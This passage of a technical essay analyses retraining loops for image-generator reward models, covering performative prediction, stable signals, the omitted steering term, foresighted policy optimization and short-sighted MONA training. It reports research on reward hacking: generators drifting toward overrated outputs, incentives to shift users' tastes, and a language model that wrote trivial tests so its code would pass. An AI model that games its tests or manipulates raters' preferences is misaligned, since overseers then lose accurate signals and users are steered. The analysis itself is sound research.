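A stable model can also be optimal. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) uses a travel-time forecast as an example. Suppose a route takes 30 minutes in dry weather and rain adds 10, but each minute of predicted delay keeps enough drivers away to shorten the trip by a quarter of a minute. A rainy-day forecast of 38 minutes is then exactly right. It is both stable and optimal, because no forecast can have an error below zero. Votes on images are more like the coin, because even a reward model that has the odds right will get many individual votes wrong. It would get fewer wrong if users agreed more.

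### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated risk minimization converges to a single stable model if

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma} < 1$$

The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model's weights move by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the least total movement that turns one into the other. The constant $L$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the weights change, and $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss. The more sharply the loss curves, the less a shift in the data moves its lowest point.

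In words, people must react to the model weakly enough relative to how firmly the data determine the best fit. The ratio $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ is also the largest share of the distance to the stable model that can remain after each round. If it is 0.5, five rounds leave at most about 3% of the original distance. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues find the same threshold for developers who take gradient steps instead of finding the exact best fit each round.

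Weak reactions also keep the stable and optimal models close together. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two models' weights differ by at most $2M\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $M$ is the maximum rate at which the loss itself changes with the data.

Retraining may never settle if people react too strongly to the model. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Each new model fits the last outcome perfectly, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1. An image app could behave like this if its users always tired of the current style. Users of a glossy generator would vote for muted pictures, and after the generator was retrained on those votes, they would vote for glossy pictures again.

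Farina and Perdomo (2026) report in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that when reactions are stronger than the threshold, a single stable model can be very hard to compute, and that without the theorem's conditions none may exist. But they prove that a random mixture of models can be stable however people respond. The models must come from a *no-regret* algorithm, one whose average loss ends up no higher than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight.

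Refitting to all past data often has this property, but refitting only to the latest batch may not. In the alternating example, if the developer refits to every outcome so far, the predictions approach one half. This is a reason to keep old votes when training a new reward model.

A stable model can still be a bad one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are always possible, no matter how they influence the data, but that they are often undesirable.

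These theorems don't apply directly to a real reward model, because it is a neural network whose loss is not convex (bowl-shaped) in its weights. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that measures sensitivity by changes in a model's predictions instead of its weights, so the loss doesn't have to be convex in the weights.

### What a collect-and-retrain cycle minimizes

An image app has two models, and only one of them meets the users. The reward model $r_k$ shapes the generator $\pi_k$, which makes the images that people vote on:

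$$r_k \rightarrow \pi_k \rightarrow \text{images} \rightarrow \text{votes} \rightarrow r_{k+1}$$

If we treat everything between $r_k$ and the new votes as the map $\mathcal{D}$, training $r_{k+1}$ on those votes is one step of repeated risk minimization. The rounds in Seedream 2.0 fit this description, and repeated DPO does too, with the generator itself as $\theta$.

Language-model developers use the same procedure. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes how developers periodically retrain the reward model on the current language model's answers, then update the language model as though the reward model were fixed. This update omits the *steering term*, the part of the full gradient that measures how the language model's current outputs change the next reward model.

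A collect-and-retrain cycle therefore adjusts to the shift the last model caused, but no step searches for a shift that would improve the next round's results. In the coin example, this cycle reaches 0.25 and never 0.333. Any incentive to influence tastes stays hidden, in Krueger and colleagues' sense, although tastes can still change a lot over successive rounds.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared releasing a model after every update with collecting more data between releases. In their simulations, releasing after every update worked better when people reacted weakly to the model, and waiting worked better when they reacted strongly.

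In practice, a developer's own models cause only some of the change in the votes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) treats each round's data as a mix of the reaction to the current model and outside changes. On Arena, which has many generators, any one developer's models may cause only a small share of the change. In an app that shows only its own generator's images, that share could be much larger.

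An app can fit the definition of performative prediction without needing the theory's methods. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that the details of a case often allow a more practical solution. For example, the developer of an image-generation app can recruit raters from outside the app without first working out how the app's users respond to every possible generator.

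### When part of people's taste lasts

The convergence condition requires weak feedback, but a popular app might influence its users strongly. Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that retraining can still find something useful, as long as part of what people report doesn't depend on the model.

Suppose the average rating of an image $x$ under the current model $f_t$ is

$$\alpha f^*(x) + \beta f_t(x)$$

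The function $f^*$ is the lasting signal, such as the qualities that people would value in a picture whichever model was in use, and $\alpha$ is its strength. The other term is feedback. If the model predicts a rating 1 point higher, people rate the image $\beta$ points higher. (The earlier formulas use $\beta$ for something else, the strength of the penalty on a generator for straying from its starting model.) Hardt's example is a video platform that displays a video more prominently when it predicts that people will watch it for longer, which makes them watch it more.

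The developer fits the next model by squared error, with an added penalty $\delta$ on large predictions. For a single image, let $m$ be the average rating and $a$ the new prediction. Apart from a constant, the loss is

$$(a - m)^2 + \delta a^2$$

Its slope is $2(a-m) + 2\delta a$, which is zero at $a = m/(1+\delta)$. Substituting the average rating for $m$ gives the update rule:

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

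At the fixed point, $f_{t+1}$ and $f_t$ are the same function $f_\delta$, so $(1+\delta-\beta) f_\delta = \alpha f^*$ and

$$f_\delta = \frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}\, f^*$$

Subtracting this from the update rule shows that each round multiplies the remaining error by $\beta/(1+\delta)$. Retraining converges if that factor lies between $-1$ and 1. The developer can make retraining converge by choosing a large enough penalty, however strong the positive feedback is.

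Take a weak signal, $\alpha = 0.2$, strong feedback, $\beta = 1.5$, and a penalty of 3. The model converges to $0.2/2.5 = 0.08$ times the lasting signal, and the error shrinks by a factor of $1.5/4 = 0.375$ per round. Now suppose the lasting signal is 1 for a calm picture and 0 for a garish one, but the first model has them the wrong way round:

| Times retrained | Calm, penalty 3 | Garish, penalty 3 | Calm, no penalty | Garish, no penalty |
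|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.069 | 0.141 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.076 | 0.053 | 0.95 | 3.375 |
| Limit | 0.08 | 0 | None | None |

With the penalty, the calm picture is ahead after three rounds. Without it, the first model's mistake grows in every round.

This example also has a stable model without the penalty, at $0.2/(1-1.5) = -0.4$ times the signal. It ranks pictures in reverse order, and people's ratings agree with it because $0.2 + 1.5 \times (-0.4) = -0.4$. So a model can perfectly match the data it causes and still reverse the lasting part of people's taste. Retraining would reach this model only if it started there, because each round moves nearby models further away.

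The penalty keeps the scores in the right order but shrinks the gaps between them to 8% of their size in the lasting signal. This wouldn't matter for some generators, such as those trained with Flow-GRPO. It divides scores by their spread within a group, so multiplying them all by the same positive number has no effect.

A developer can rescale the model to a fixed overall size after each round instead of using a penalty. Hardt proves that rescaling also recovers the direction of the signal under any amount of positive feedback, unless the first model points exactly the opposite way. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the model and the signal. Each round multiplies $\tan(\varphi/2)$ by at most $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is 0.88 in this example. If the model starts at 90 degrees to the signal, the angle is at most 32 degrees after ten rounds and 9 degrees after twenty. At twelve weeks a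 round, twenty rounds would take more than four and a half years.

For yes-or-no answers, Hardt derives the same kind of update without a penalty. The chance of a yes is $\sigma(\alpha f^* + \beta f_t)$, where $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula. If each item $x$ is a pair of images and $f_t$ is the gap between their scores, this describes pairwise votes. Retraining then settles only if $\beta$ is between $-1$ and 1. The simple update rule would no longer hold if the squared penalty were added to this loss, so the worked example above is closer to an app that collects ratings from 1 to 5. Rescaling should still work for votes, because Hardt's proof relies only on the update rule.

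### Does an image app meet the conditions?

Hardt's result requires a lasting component of taste. The dislike of garbled lettering and extra fingers probably lasts, whatever images people have been looking at. Whether a taste for gloss or saturated colour lasts is less clear, because a generator's own images might teach people to like them. If no part of taste lasts, $\alpha$ is zero and the penalized model converges to the same score for every picture.

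A signal can also be stable without being good. If people have always clicked on bright pictures at first glance, that habit is stable, and a retrained model will learn it.

Feedback that differs between styles can reverse the ranking. Hardt lets $\beta$ depend on the item, so each item's limit is its own signal divided by $1+\delta-\beta$. Suppose the signal, the lasting part of the rating, is 0.2 for muted pictures and 0.16 for vivid ones, but familiarity helps vivid pictures more, with $\beta = 2.5$ compared with 0.5 for muted ones. With a penalty of $\delta = 3$, muted pictures end up at $0.2/3.5 = 0.057$ and vivid ones at $0.16/1.5 = 0.107$, so vivid pictures wrongly rank higher. A penalty above 9.5 would restore the right order, but it would also make all the scores very small, and with a limited number of votes the difference might be too small to distinguish from noise.

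The result also requires every kind of image to keep appearing, though models may change how often people see each kind by any amount. With unlimited data, even a rarely shown style would get enough votes to correct a reward model that underrates it, but an app has limited data and may get too few.

A bigger difference is that users of an image app never see the reward model's scores. In Hardt's formula, a higher prediction for an item directly raises its rating. In an app, a higher score for a style raises its ratings only if the generator then produces more of that style and seeing more of it makes people like it more. The experiments with paintings found that repeated exposure can raise or lower liking, so $\beta$ could be negative for some styles.

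The mix of images also responds nonlinearly to scores. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best generator multiplies the odds of a style by $e^{g/\lambda}$, where $g$ is the style's score advantage and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If two styles start out equally common and one scores 0.1 higher, the favoured style makes up 73% of the images when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and more than 99.99% when $\lambda$ is 0.01. With a penalty as weak as 0.01, a tiny change in the scores could switch which style almost everyone sees, which is close to the sudden jump that made the predictions alternate between 0 and 1.

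A style can also affect opinions of similar ones, for example when familiarity with neon cities changes how people judge neon portraits. Hardt's more general theorem covers such spillovers if they are linear and weak enough overall. It also allows the lasting signal and the feedback to drift over time, in which case the effect of the starting point fades but retraining may never settle. None of these versions covers a generator that switches abruptly between styles.

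### Measuring the feedback

Hardt shows how to calculate $\beta$ from three successive models. Subtracting one update from the next cancels the lasting signal, so each change in the predictions is $\beta/(1+\delta)$ times the previous change. For a single image,

$$\beta = (1+\delta)\,\frac{f_{t+2} - f_{t+1}}{f_{t+1} - f_t}$$

If three successive models trained without a penalty give an image scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.38, the changes are 0.2 and 0.18, so $\beta = 0.18/0.2 = 0.9$. The lasting part is $\alpha f^* = 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0 = 0.2$. The stable score is therefore $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$, and the developer could set the score to that value immediately. Ordinary retraining would need 44 rounds to come within 1% of it, or about ten years at twelve weeks a round.

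An image developer could try this by scoring one fixed set of pictures with three successive reward models, but small errors in the scores can change the estimate a lot. If noise in the votes raised the third score from 0.38 to 0.43, the estimate would rise from 0.9 to 1.15, which would wrongly suggest that retraining never settles. Combining many pictures would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't correct for tastes that change for outside reasons. Suppose there is no feedback, and a popular film makes people like a style more, moving its true score from 0.2 in one round to 0.38 in the next. The three models again give 0, 0.2 and 0.38, so the formula gives 0.9 even though $\beta$ is zero.

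To separate these explanations, a developer needs people who did not see the model's images. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test of this kind for predictions in general, in which they assign predictions to people at random and compare what happens. Random assignment matters because a model normally gives different predictions to people who already differ. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, also treat detecting feedback as a causal question and randomize predictions within a live system.

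The developer of an image app could test whether its generator changes users' taste by randomly assigning new users to the current generator or to one with a different style. After three months, both groups would compare the same pairs of pictures, including new ones that neither group had seen. An outside influence such as a popular film would affect both groups alike, so any difference beyond chance would come from the generators. The developer would also have to invite people who had quit the app, or a difference in who stayed could look like a change in taste. A public gallery would blur the comparison by showing each group the other's images.

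The same experiment could be used to estimate $\beta$. Suppose 60% of the exposed group choose the current generator's style over another, compared with 50% of the other group. In Bradley-Terry terms, the gap between the two styles' scores is 0.41 larger in the exposed group. If that gap differed by 0.5 between the reward models behind the two generators, then $\beta$ is about $0.41/0.5 = 0.8$. This estimate assumes that Hardt's yes-or-no formula fits the app and that three months of exposure corresponds to one round.

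Gower-Winter and Krempl also estimate how many people such a test needs in each group:

$$N = 3.841 \times \frac{2(p_0+p_1) - (p_0+p_1)^2}{2(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of the two groups that give a particular answer, and 3.841 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The formula gives about 190 people per group for shares of 50% and 60%, about 240 for the 48% and 57% in Cutting's classroom experiment, and about 4,800 for 50% and 52%.

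These numbers are minimums. With exactly that many people, an effect of the assumed size would reach significance only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly twice as many. The formula also counts one answer per person, and a hundred votes from one user provide less information than single votes from a hundred users.

Small effects can matter to a company. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study of search advertising to put a lower limit on how far a platform can steer its users. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, a 21% increase on a very low base. An app could produce this effect of placement on clicks without changing anyone's taste.

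Comparing averages can also miss large effects that cancel out. Gower-Winter and Krempl assume that predictions affect everyone in the same way. If three months of glossy pictures made half the users fonder of gloss and the other half tired of it, their average might be the same as the comparison group's. The developer could ask everyone to rate some pictures before the experiment, then look for separate effects among people who initially liked gloss and people who didn't.

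## The term that ordinary training leaves out of the gradient

When a developer keeps retraining the reward model on users' reactions, a small change to the generator affects its later scores by changing both the images and the reward model that will score them. Ordinary training accounts only for the change in the images. Gauthier and colleagues derive a formula for the effect through the reward model and argue that leaving it out makes repeated retraining go wrong. Their paper concerns language models, but the derivation assumes only a model that makes outputs and a reward model that learns from reactions to them, so it also applies to image generators.

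### The generator goes first

Write $\theta$ for the generator's weights and $\phi$ for the reward model's. The generator's objective $\mathcal{J}(\theta,\phi)$ is the average score of its images, minus the usual penalty for straying from the starting model. The reward model has a loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi)$ on those same images. Once the developer has settled on a generator, refitting the reward model gives the weights

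$$\phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi \mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi)$$

Economists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds. Here the generator leads and the reward model follows. The leader's result depends on the response, so the full objective is

$$F(\theta) = \mathcal{J}\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big)$$

To find its slope, start with the refitted reward model. Its weights minimize the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to $\phi$ is zero. A small change in $\theta$ changes the images and tilts the loss, and $\phi$ has to move until the slope is zero again. Solving for that movement gives

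$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal{L}$$

The matrix $\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal{L}$ records how much the loss tilts. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to $\phi$ and measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A sharply curved loss holds the weights in place. The chain rule then splits the full gradient into two parts:

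$$\nabla_\theta F = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}}_{\text{ordinary policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi \mathcal{J}}_{\text{steering term}}$$

The ordinary part of the gradient holds the reward model's weights, $\phi$, fixed. DDPO, Flow-GRPO and similar methods for image generators estimate only this part. The steering term combines how much a change in the generator moves these weights with how much that movement raises or lowers the generator's average score.

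Ordinary training has no performative incentive in the sense that its update omits the term that measures an image's effect on the next reward model. Training therefore does not reward images for influencing that model, although they still influence it.

### What one image does to the reward model

The steering term is easier to interpret with the *influence function*, a statistical tool that measures how a fitted model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They used it to estimate how a model's predictions would differ without a particular training example, because retraining the model once for every example would have taken far too long.

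Suppose 100 users have rated an image, with an average of 3, and the model is a single number chosen to minimize the squared error, so it is also 3. The influence of one more rating of 5 is $5 - 3 = 2$ per unit of weight. One rating added to a hundred has a weight of 0.01, so the estimated rise is 0.02. The actual new average is 305/101, or about 3.0198, which is very close to the estimate.

In general, the influence of image $x$ for prompt $c$ is

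$$\mathcal{I}(c,x) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi \ell(c,x;\phi^*)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on that image. The gradient gives the direction in which the image pulls the weights, and the inverse Hessian converts the pull into a movement.

Gauthier and colleagues prove that the steering term has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient, but with a number based on influence in place of the score. Adding the two numbers gives what they call the *effective reward*:

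$$\tilde r(c,x) = r_{\phi^*}(c,x) + \big\langle \bar g,\; \mathcal{I}(c,x)\big\rangle$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average of $\nabla_\phi r$ over the generator's current images, which is the direction of change in $\phi$ that raises their average score fastest. The second part is positive if giving the image more weight in the next training set would raise the average score, and negative if it would lower it. Maximizing $F$ is equivalent to ordinary training on the effective reward.

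With pairwise votes, how strongly a comparison shifts the reward model in retraining is proportional to the model's overconfidence, which is the predicted chance that an image wins minus the share of users who choose it. If the model predicts an 88% chance of winning and 60% of users choose the image, the overconfidence is 0.28, and retraining will reduce the image's lead.

### An example with one dial

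The following example is invented and much simpler than any real app. The generator controls only the saturation of its pictures, $y$, and users' true liking for a picture is

$$U(y) = y(4-y)$$

Users rate a picture with saturation $y$ at $y(4-y)$ points, so they give 4 points to their favorite saturation, $y=2$, and 0 points to a grey picture ($y=0$) or a garish one ($y=4$). The reward model is a straight line through zero, $wy$, which can't represent that curve. After each small change to the generator, the developer collects ratings at the current saturation $t$ and refits the slope $w$. An exact fit requires $wt = t(4-t)$, so $w = 4-t$.

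Ordinary training raises the saturation for as long as the slope is positive. The saturation passes 2, where users are happiest, and stops at 4, where liking is 0. At every step, the reward model scores the current picture exactly right, but between 2 and 4 it wrongly predicts that a slightly more saturated picture would be better.

After refitting, the generator's score is $F(t) = t(4-t)$. The slope of this score is

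$$4-2t = \underbrace{(4-t)}_{\text{ordinary}} \;\underbrace{-\,t}_{\text{steering}}$$

At $t=3$ the ordinary part of the gradient is 1 and the omitted part is −3. The ordinary part alone would raise the saturation, but the total of −2 lowers it. Training on both parts ends at $t=2$, with a liking of 4.

The effective reward shows where the −3 comes from. With the generator at $t=3$, three possible pictures compare as follows:

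| Saturation | Reward model's score | Added for effect on next reward model | Effective reward | True liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | +1.33 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | −5.33 | −1.33 | 0 |

If the generator also made a few pictures at a saturation of 4, users would give them 0 points where the reward model had predicted 4. The refitted slope would fall, lowering the scores of all the generator's pictures. The effective reward lowers the garish picture's score to account for this, so it ranks the three pictures as users do, while the ordinary score ranks them in reverse.

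Gauthier and colleagues call the failure of ordinary training *alignment collapse*. The generator shifts toward outputs that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those outputs doesn't correct this shift. They argue that the new data can reinforce the reward model's errors. Even when retraining corrects an error, the generator may already have moved to another region where the reward model is unreliable.

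They also prove that ordinary training overshoots in a simplified case, where a linear reward model has many weights and the generator moves straight to the highest-scoring output each round. All the outputs then lie along the direction of the reward model's starting weights, so the reward model gets no data about any other direction. Under some conditions on the learning rate and starting point, the outputs settle beyond the best point on that line.

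### When taste follows exposure

Gauthier and colleagues assume a true utility that doesn't depend on what the generator has shown people. To see what changes without that assumption, suppose that users who have seen a lot of saturated pictures come to like them more. After exposure to saturation $t$, their liking for a picture is

$$y(4 + 0.5t - y)$$

The fitted slope is now $w = 4 - 0.5t$, so the score after refitting is $F(t) = t(4-0.5t)$. Its slope has three parts:

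$$4 - t = \underbrace{(4-0.5t)}_{\text{ordinary}} \;\underbrace{-\,t}_{\text{reward-model correction}} \;\underbrace{+\,0.5t}_{\text{payment for moving taste}}$$

At $t=3$ the three terms are 2.5, −3 and +1.5. The −3 corrects the straight line's error, as before. The +1.5 rewards the generator for making users fonder of saturation, which is a performative incentive to change their taste. Training on the full gradient now ends at $t=4$ instead of $t=2$. The resulting picture is worth 8 to the changed raters and 0 to the original ones.

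Ordinary training doesn't reward changing raters' taste, but in this example it changes their taste more than training that includes the omitted term. It ends at $t=8$, where the fitted slope reaches zero. The picture it produces there is worth −32 to the original raters and only 0 to the raters whose taste has changed.

Foresight has both effects for the same reason. Suppose the developer trains the reward model by squared error on ratings of the current generator's images, and the model adds an adjustable constant to every score. At the best fit, the average score in $F$ equals the average rating users give, because otherwise changing the constant would lower the loss. Training on the full gradient therefore raises that average rating by whatever means are available. If users' tastes are fixed, the only way is to make pictures they like better, but if tastes can change, training can also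 raise ratings by changing them.

Neither pairwise votes nor a reward model trained partly on older images guarantees this equality. In those cases, the generator might also gain from images that lead the next reward model to overrate it. Gauthier and colleagues note that an output earns a bonus if it pushes the reward model toward overestimating its own reward. They acknowledge that a higher value of the full objective doesn't imply higher true utility. They defend foresight by arguing that it keeps the generator in regions where the reward model is more reliable. That is plausible when true preferences are fixed, but the argument doesn't address a generator that changes them.

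### The missing term in an older image generator

Researchers had already restored a term like this in image generation. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. The usual generator update treats the discriminator as fixed, although it will soon adapt. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) computed several of the discriminator's future training steps and let the generator's gradient pass through them. They called the added term "the missing gradient term".

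The term discourages a generator from making only one kind of picture, because the discriminator would quickly learn to reject that kind. In one test, the training data contained 1,000 combinations of three handwritten digits. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, ordinary training produced about 31 of these on average, and looking ahead ten steps produced about 327. With a discriminator half the generator's size, the averages were 628 and 817.

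In a GAN, the two networks have exactly opposite objectives. Once the discriminator has fully adapted, a tiny change in its weights has almost no effect on the generator's loss, so the missing steering term shrinks to zero. A reward model is trained to make accurate predictions, not to give the generator low scores, so refitting it completely doesn't remove the term. In the saturation example, the term is −3 even though the reward model fits the current picture perfectly.

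The discriminator also compares generated pictures with a fixed set of real ones, so the generator has no taste to change. These results support the corrective side of foresight, but they aren't evidence about whether foresight would lead a generator to change users' tastes.

### Putting the term back

Gauthier and colleagues propose *foresighted policy optimization*, or FPO, which adds the steering term to the ordinary objective with an adjustable strength $\gamma$. Computing the term exactly is impractical because it requires the inverse of the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a reward model with a million weights. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence functions for a different purpose, also calls the exact calculation intractable at the scale of modern language models.

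FPO therefore makes three simplifications. It treats the Hessian as the identity matrix, so that the loss curves equally in every direction. It counts only an output's effect on its own score, ignoring the effect on the scores of other outputs. And it uses the reward model's current weights instead of the refitted ones. For ratings with squared error, this leaves the correction

$$-\big(r(c,x) - U(c,x)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(c,x)\big\|^2$$

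The omitted term penalizes overrated outputs and gives underrated ones a bonus. Both adjustments are larger when the reward model's score for the output is easy to shift.

In the full steering term, an output can earn a bonus by raising the scores of the generator's other work. FPO's second simplification removes this bonus, so the tests don't show what training on the complete term would do.

This *relaxed* version needs the true utility $U$, which a developer doesn't have. So Gauthier and colleagues also built a *lookahead* version, which estimates the reward model's overconfidence from how its predictions change. If an output's predicted lead shrinks after an update, the reward model was probably overconfident about it. In their language-model run, this estimate had the right sign in 93% of cases.

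The lookahead version would have trouble with changing taste. If an app's users had come to like vivid pictures more since the last update, the predicted lead of those pictures would grow. The correction would treat this growth as evidence that the reward model had underrated them, and would give them a bonus. This problem follows from the method's design, but the language-model test could not have revealed it because the simulated rater never changed.

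### How well FPO worked

The first main test was a simulation in which each output was a list of ten numbers. True utility peaked sharply at one list. Each of the 4,000 rounds added five new outputs, and the reward model, a small neural network, trained only on the latest 50. Ordinary training moved toward the peak at first and then drifted away. Training with the relaxed correction ended close to the peak, and the result was similar across five random starts.

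The correction contains the true utility $U$. When $\gamma\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$ equals 1, the score plus the correction is $r - (r-U) = U$, so the generator trains directly on true utility. In another simulation by the same team, with 50 numbers and a linear reward model, $\gamma\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$ is 1.2 at the ideal output. The score plus the correction there is $1.2U - 0.2r$, which is mostly true utility. Some of the improvement may therefore come from access to $U$ rather than from foresight. A fairer comparison would give ordinary training the same access.

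The second test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. At each of 500 steps, the model wrote eight short replies to a prompt, and training made the highest-scoring reply more likely. A frozen copy of the original model replaced human raters, and its preferences depended on the probability it assigned to each reply's wording. Only the last layer of the reward model could change.

Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 prompts in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods:

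| Comparison with ordinary training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO, with access to true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, without access | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The second row is the relevant one for a developer, and it shows a small advantage, with a win rate of 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. On the 59 prompts designed to mislead a model, lookahead FPO won 21 comparisons and lost 17, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither version noticeably changed the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test.

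The published significance tests treat the prompts as the sample, but all the training runs used the same random seed, so the tests don't measure how much the results would vary if someone retrained the models. The results also seem to depend on the set-up. In a May 2026 version of the paper, which used a different judge, relaxed FPO had a win rate of 56.6%. That version's method for developers without access to true preferences had a win rate of only 50.9%. It penalized every output whose score was easy to shift, whether the reward model overrated or underrated it.

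Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Their language-model experiment is small (it ran on a laptop in about ten hours, apart from the judging), and their derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, or bowl-shaped, a condition that Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem also requires. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) points to a similar assumption behind influence functions. In the ten-number simulation, the assumption failed at all 81 points where the team checked it.

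The simplified correction pointed in nearly the same direction as one computed with the inverse Hessian, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical directions. This supports the simplification, but it doesn't show that either calculation predicts how a real reward model would change after retraining, because the inverse-Hessian formula's guarantee doesn't hold when the loss isn't convex.

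Retraining the reward model with and without particular images would directly test their predicted influence. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies influence functions to human feedback data, so the tools for this test exist. None of Gauthier and colleagues' experiments used an image generator or human raters.

### Correcting errors without foresight

Gauthier and colleagues also found that ordinary training avoided most of the collapse in the ten-number simulation when they enlarged the reward model from 32 to 256 units per layer. Increasing its memory from 1 output to 500 didn't reliably help, but keeping every past output brought ordinary training close to the true peak.

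In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) put a small language model through four rounds of feedback and retraining, using a larger, fixed reward model as the simulated rater. After the first round, training too hard against the learned reward drove the simulated rater's scores below zero. By the fourth round, the scores stayed positive even when the model had moved just as far from its starting point.

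Keeping the preference data from all rounds worked best. Restarting the language model from its original weights each round also helped. A model carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier damage. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between the learned reward and the simulated rater's scores remained after the fourth.

The two papers are compatible. Collapse was worst with a small reward model, little memory and a generator that never restarted, and developers can change all three. Image developers also sometimes start with broader data. The Arena votes, for instance, cover many generators rather than 50 outputs of a single model.

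The saturation example shows why a better reward model may be preferable to foresight. If the developer replaces the straight line with a reward model that fits the whole curve of current users' liking, ordinary training stops where those users want neither more nor less saturation, at $t = 2.67$. If the raters come from outside the app and their taste never changes, training stops at $t = 2$.

| Method, when app users' taste follows exposure | Final saturation | Worth to current users | Worth to original raters |
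|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, straight-line reward model | 8 | 0 | −32 |
| Full gradient, either reward model | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Ordinary training, whole curve | 2.67 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary training, whole curve, outside raters | 2 | 6 | 4 |

In this example, once the reward model fits the whole curve, foresight adds only a reward for changing users' taste. That reward raises current users' score from 7.1 to 8 and lowers the original raters' score by 3.6. Someone who thinks only current users' taste counts would see this as an improvement.

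Real reward models will never fit the whole curve, so foresight could still correct errors that remain even with better data. Keeping all past votes is also a drawback when tastes change for outside reasons.

### The case for short-sighted training

The opposite proposal is to keep training short-sighted on purpose. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) rewards each step of a task separately, so that no step gains from making a later reward easier to earn. It uses Everitt and colleagues' causal test to prove that such training removes the incentive to control later states and rewards.

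One experiment resembles the steering problem. A language model first wrote test cases for a programming task, then wrote code that had to pass them. Training on the sum of both rewards taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code was poor. Rewarding each step separately led to a lower measured reward, but the code did much better on independent tests.

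Writing easy tests corresponds to making images that lead to a more generous reward model. In this experiment, credit for later rewards caused the exploitation that Gauthier and colleagues expect foresight to prevent. The difference is that the early step in FPO's tests could change only the reward model's errors, not the true preferences, whereas the programming model could lower the standard itself. An image app whose users' tastes respond to its pictures can change both the reward model's errors and the preferences it is meant to learn.

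Short-sighted training also has drawbacks. Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can miss good strategies that no overseer would have thought of, and they don't recommend their method for today's systems, where they consider the risks limited. The method also can't stop a model from exploiting, in a single step, a flaw such as voters' weakness for eye-catching colours.

The case for restoring the steering term looks weak at present for an app that collects votes from its own users. In the tests, a larger reward model and more complete data corrected much of the same error without rewarding the generator for changing anyone's taste. The case is stronger when the raters never see the generator's other images, because the generator then has little chance to change their taste.

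MONA suggests another way to add foresight. An overseer can reward a step for its expected future benefit, as long as the overseer judges the step before seeing its outcome. The staff of an image app could mark down a style they expect to become tiresome, or one they think the reward model overrates. Basing the marks on users' later votes would again reward the model for influencing those votes. Farquhar and colleagues found that exploitation across several steps could return when approval depended on real outcomes.

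## What happens when models are retrained on the images users choose

A developer can train the next generator to imitate the images that users picked, without using rewards. The training objective then has no term for an image's effect on later tastes, but repeating the training can still greatly change the generator's output and perhaps its users' tastes.

Some training data already consists of images that users chose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of JourneyDB, a public dataset of Midjourney images. Midjourney offered four pictures for each prompt, users asked for a larger version of the one they liked, and only the enlarged pictures went into the dataset. A generator trained on JourneyDB therefore learns from users' choices, although the dataset contains no scores or rejected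 pictures.

### Selection with fixed tastes

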